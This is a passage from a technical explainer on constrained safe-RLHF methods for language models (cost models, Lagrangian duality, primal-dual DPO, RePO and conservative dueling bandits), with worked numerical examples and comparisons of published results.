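Comparisons determine cost, like reward, only up to a constant for each prompt, so they alone can't show whether a policy meets a fixed limit. Suppose annotators judge A more harmful than B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a cost gap of 2. The table shows three pairs of costs that fit this equally well, with β = 0.5 and a limit of 0 on expected cost.

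| Cost of A | Cost of B | A labelled unsafe | B labelled unsafe | Constrained optimum gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 50% | 12% | 65% of the time |
| 1 | −1 | 73% | 27% | 50% of the time |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | never |

Dai and colleagues set the zero point of the cost by having annotators also label each response safe or unsafe. The cost model is trained as if each label were a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is zero, so a response with cost c has probability σ(c) of being labelled unsafe, where σ is the logistic function. At a cost of zero that probability is one half, so a developer may want to set the cost limit well below zero. The method also assumes that annotators are as consistent when they label single responses as when they compare two.

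Other papers supply the missing information differently, or not at all. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains its cost model on labelled examples instead of comparisons, partly because a comparison of two harmless responses forces the model to give one of them a higher cost. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) sets the limit as a required improvement over the reference policy, so any constant added to the scores cancels, but a policy can improve on a harmful reference policy and still be harmful. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) sets absolute limits on scores fitted to comparisons alone, so its theory leaves the zero of those scores undetermined. Its experiments avoid the problem by using the cost model from Dai and colleagues.

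### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

The standard way to handle the limit is to put a price on cost. After shifting the cost so that the limit is zero, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the *multiplier* λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ, this is J with r − λc in place of r, so the earlier derivation gives the best policy:

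π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y))/β).

In the middle row of the table, A has cost 1 and B has cost −1. The best policy gives A 65% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 0.153 and 3% at λ = 1. The expected cost equals the limit only at λ = 0.153.

Dai and colleagues adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. They found this gave a better balance of helpfulness and safety than seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100. In theory, the right fixed multiplier leads to the same policy, so the advantage probably comes from the wide spacing of the values they tried, or from how the policy changes during training.

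### When the multiplier gives the constrained optimum

Let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches for a given λ. A policy within the limit has an expected cost of zero or less, so its L is at least its J. D(λ) is therefore never below J at the constrained optimum. *Strong duality* holds if the minimum of D equals that J. In the example, D is lowest at λ = 0.153, where it is 0.39, the same as J for the policy that gives A half the time.

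Strong duality holds when training can choose among all policies and at least one of them has an expected cost strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*). This is because averaging the probabilities of two policies, with any weights, gives another policy. Its expected reward and cost are the weighted averages of theirs, and its KL divergence is no higher than the weighted average of theirs.

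*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this to avoid repeated training. D(λ) equals β times the average of log Z(x), where Z(x) is an average over the reference policy's responses, computed with r − λc as the reward. A developer can therefore find the best multiplier from those responses and then train the policy once.

A network's parameters don't have this mixing property, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their probabilities. Suppose a network could represent only two policies, a harmful one with J = 1 and an expected cost of 1, and an overcautious one with J = 0 and an expected cost of −1. Only the overcautious policy is within the limit, so the best J is 0. But D(λ) is the larger of 1 − λ and λ, so its lowest value is 0.5. This difference of 0.5 is the *duality gap*. As λ passes 0.5, the best policy switches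 from the harmful one to the overcautious one, and no multiplier produces a policy in between.

*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* bounds the loss from a network's limited choice of policies. Let ν measure how far a policy can be from the nearest one the network can represent, and let M be the largest size of the rewards and constraint scores. The lowest value of D over the network's policies is then within

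(M + β + M · ‖λ‖₁) · ν

of J at the constrained optimum over all policies, where ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. The trained policy itself has a weaker guarantee, with both its shortfall in reward and its violation of the limit of order √ν. With M = 1, β = 0.1, one multiplier equal to 1 and ν = 0.01, the first bound is 0.021, but √ν is 0.1. So the policy may exceed its limit noticeably even when the duality gap is small, and nobody knows ν for a real language model.

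The paper's method trains the policy for the current multiplier, updates the multiplier and repeats. In the experiments, the policy had to improve the constraint score by between 3 and 9 over the reference policy. The theory does not establish how many comparisons the method needs.

### Primal-dual DPO

DPO doesn't apply directly to this problem, because nobody has comparisons generated by r − λc. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) observed in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that a developer can take a policy already trained for reward and train it for safety. Their bounds depend on how far the chosen multiplier λ is from its optimal value, which the algorithm has no way to find.

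Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also begin with a reward-trained policy, but update the multiplier. They rearrange the formula for π_λ to give the cost gap between two responses:

c(x, A) − c(x, B) = (reward gap − DPO margin of π_λ)/λ.

The harm comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with this cost gap, so they can train the policy directly. The algorithm has five steps.

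1. Train a policy with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. Its margins supply the reward gaps.
2. For the current λ, fit a second policy to the harm comparisons using the formula above.
3. Sample responses from this policy, ask several annotators whether each one is safe, and convert the share of "unsafe" labels into a cost.
4. Raise λ if the average cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below.
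5. Repeat steps 2–4 K times, then return one of the K policies at random.

In the running example with λ = 0.153, the cost gap of 2 requires a margin of 1 − 0.306 = 0.694, and the policy with this margin gives A half the time, as it should. Du and colleagues prove that step 2 has the same solutions as fitting separate reward and cost models and maximising L. Step 2 needs two models in memory instead of three.

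The third step can be unstable with few annotators. If ten people label A, whose true cost is 1, all ten call it unsafe about 4% of the time, and the estimated cost is then infinite. The algorithm limits the damage by capping λ at 2ρ, where the developer must know a ρ at least as large as

(J at the constrained optimum − J of a safe policy) / (how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit).

In the example, the policy that always gives B has J = −0.11 and a cost of −1, so ρ must be at least 0.5.

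Du and colleagues' main theorem bounds the shortfall in J by a term of order 1/√K plus an error B, and the violation of the cost limit by a term of order 1/√K plus B/ρ. B includes the error from the safety labels, which shrinks with more sampled responses and more labels for each one. B also includes the error from both sets of comparisons, which depends on how well each set covers the constrained optimum and every policy trained along the way. Single-policy coverage is therefore not enough, and a developer can't check the requirement before training because the later policies don't exist yet.

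The bound is also weak because it measures coverage of each response on its own, instead of relative to a baseline response, so it includes uncertainty about the constant that comparisons can never determine. With m possible responses to each prompt, this part of B is at least 2(ρC + R)/√m, where C and R are the largest cost and reward. In a two-response problem with ρ = C = R = 1, this part is at least 2.8 however many comparisons there are. The policy in step 2 depends only on gaps, so a better proof could probably remove this part. With free text, this part hardly matters because m is so large, but B also has a factor that grows with the number of possible prompts and responses.

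Du and colleagues also give an online version that needs no coverage in the original data, because it collects new comparisons and adds a bonus for poorly covered responses. Its bound still depends on the number of prompts and responses. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses per prompt and the same values of ρ, C and R, reducing the comparison error to 0.1 takes about a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

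The experiments mostly used simpler versions. One held λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it didn't enforce a limit. Another updated λ using the cost model from Dai and colleagues instead of annotators. Both had better combinations of helpfulness and safety scores than the competing models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On safe RLHF's own test prompts, Dai and colleagues' final model did better, though it required training three models.

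### Why ordinary updates oscillate

Returning a random policy from the list is awkward in practice because the theorem limits only the average cost of the K policies, so some may far exceed the limit while others are overcautious. Developers normally deploy the last policy, but ordinary updates of the policy and multiplier are not guaranteed to converge.

Li and colleagues show this with two responses. The first has reward 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has reward 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, so the policy may give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. The constrained optimum is the reference policy, with λ = 1, which gives both responses a combined score of 0.3.

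The next table shows ordinary updates starting from the reference policy and λ = 0. Both step sizes are 0.6, as in Li and colleagues' example. Each update uses the previous values of both the policy and the multiplier.

| Step | Probability of first response | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 2.31 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 2.13 |

The multiplier λ keeps rising while the policy violates the limit. By the time the policy is nearly back at 30%, λ is more than twice its correct value and pushes the policy far past 30%. Even from a start near the optimum, the distance from the optimum grows by about 2% per step. If each multiplier update instead uses the newly updated policy, the distance near the optimum shrinks by about 1.5% per step, so the order of the updates also matters in this example.

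*Optimistic* updates adjust the multiplier based on where the policy is heading. The version Li and colleagues use for language models bases the adjustment on twice the current violation minus the previous one. Between steps 9 and 10 of the ordinary run, the probability of the first response falls from 0.65 to 0.50, so the violation falls from 0.35 to 0.20. An optimistic update would use 2 × 0.20 − 0.35 = 0.05, so the multiplier would almost stop rising before the policy reached the limit. This resembles the trial step that EGPO uses in Nash learning, where the two players can also circle the equilibrium.

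When each response has its own parameter, Li and colleagues prove *last-iterate convergence*: the policy and multiplier from the final step approach the optimum, and the bound on their error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability. For network parameters, they prove only that the final policy comes within some distance of the optimum. That distance depends on the size of the errors in each update and on the minimum probability, which is extremely small for long responses. The theorem also takes the fitted rewards and costs as given, so its bound doesn't account for errors in them.

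In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both reward and safety than ordinary updates did. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable, so the test does not show how much optimism helps a developer who can use smaller steps.

### Average limits and limits on every prompt

Every guarantee so far concerns cost averaged over prompts, so a policy can meet the limit and still answer some kinds of prompts unsafely. Suppose 95% of prompts ask about cooking and the policy's answers have a cost of −4, while the other 5% ask about medication doses and the answers have a cost of 10. The average cost is −3.3, which meets a limit of −3. That limit looks strict because annotators call a response with a cost of −3 unsafe less than 5% of the time, but they would call nearly every answer about doses unsafe.

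Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Better training wouldn't prevent it, because even the optimal policy under the constraint uses one multiplier for all prompts and allows harm wherever it adds the most reward. If the policy makes a harmless recipe even more harmless, it can do more harm on other prompts and still meet the constraint.

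If the average cost is limited separately for each prompt, the formula for π_λ still gives the optimum, but every prompt needs its own multiplier, including unseen prompts. Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every response, but they relaxed this to a limit on the average because the stricter limit was too hard to enforce.

Peng and colleagues' method, *RePO*, replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones in the average. The average of max(c, 0) is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy never gives an unsafe response. Slater's condition therefore fails, and RePO uses a penalty weight that only increases instead of an ordinary multiplier. A language model usually gives every response some probability, so a finite penalty makes unsafe responses rare but doesn't rule them out. In the running example, where A has cost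 1, a penalty weight of 2.6 reduces the probability of A to 1%.

The table shows Peng and colleagues' results, with a cost limit of zero.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
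| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the third row, the policy is well within the average limit, but the same cost model classifies 23% of its responses as unsafe. GPT-4 classified many more responses as unsafe in every row. Part of that difference may come from the prompts, since most of those used in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets, but a policy can also learn to satisfy a cost model without becoming equally safe.

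Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address rare but very harmful responses by comparing whole distributions of cost. Their limit, *first-order stochastic dominance*, requires the trained policy to exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference policy does. This prevents a policy from offsetting a few very harmful responses with many very safe ones, but it still allows such responses as often as the reference policy produces them. A developer also has only a sample from which to judge whether a policy meets its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a method that addresses this by replacing the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

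### Staying above a baseline while learning

A company that collects comparisons from its users may also want a limit that keeps them from seeing much worse responses during training than its existing system gives. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) defines such a limit without an absolute scale. A response's score is its probability of beating the best available response, which depends only on the reward gap between them and is at most one half. Users see a pair of responses each round, and the better response's score, summed over all rounds so far, must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

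The algorithm for linear rewards keeps a running surplus. Suppose the baseline's reward is 1 below the best, so its score is 0.27, and α is 5%. If the data guarantee that the average reward of a proposed pair is within g of the best, showing that pair changes the surplus by at least

0.5 − g/4 − 0.95 × 0.27.

This is positive for g below about 0.98. A more uncertain pair, with g = 1.5, could reduce the surplus by 0.13, so the learner shows it only if the surplus is at least that large. Otherwise it shows the baseline with an informative partner, which adds at least 0.013. Ten such rounds would add enough surplus to show the uncertain pair. Comparing the baseline with itself would be just as safe, but the result would be random and teach the learner nothing.

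With probability 1 − δ, the limit holds in every round. For d features, regret after T rounds is of order

κ · d√T + κ² · d² · Δ/(α² · s²),

where κ is again the largest value of 1/σ'(gap), Δ is the largest possible reward gap between the best response and the baseline, and s is the baseline's lowest possible score. The second term is the price of caution. It doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. With d = 10, reward gaps up to 2 and the baseline above, it is about 50 million, and the first term overtakes it only after roughly 280 billion rounds. A similar algorithm covers general reward functions.

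The simulations were much more favourable. Over 10,000 rounds with α = 5%, the ordinary algorithm's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The cautious algorithm never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the ordinary algorithm's. However, Deb and colleagues reduced the cautious algorithm's confidence widths to a twentieth of their theoretical size, so the proof doesn't cover these runs.

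The learner must know the baseline's score, or at least bounds on it. Because the limit applies to a running total, good early rounds can offset poor later ones, much as safe prompts offset unsafe ones under an average cost limit. Deb and colleagues leave open how to enforce the limit in every round. The score measures only what users prefer, so a harmful response that users like would satisfy the limit unless the developer collects separate comparisons for harm.
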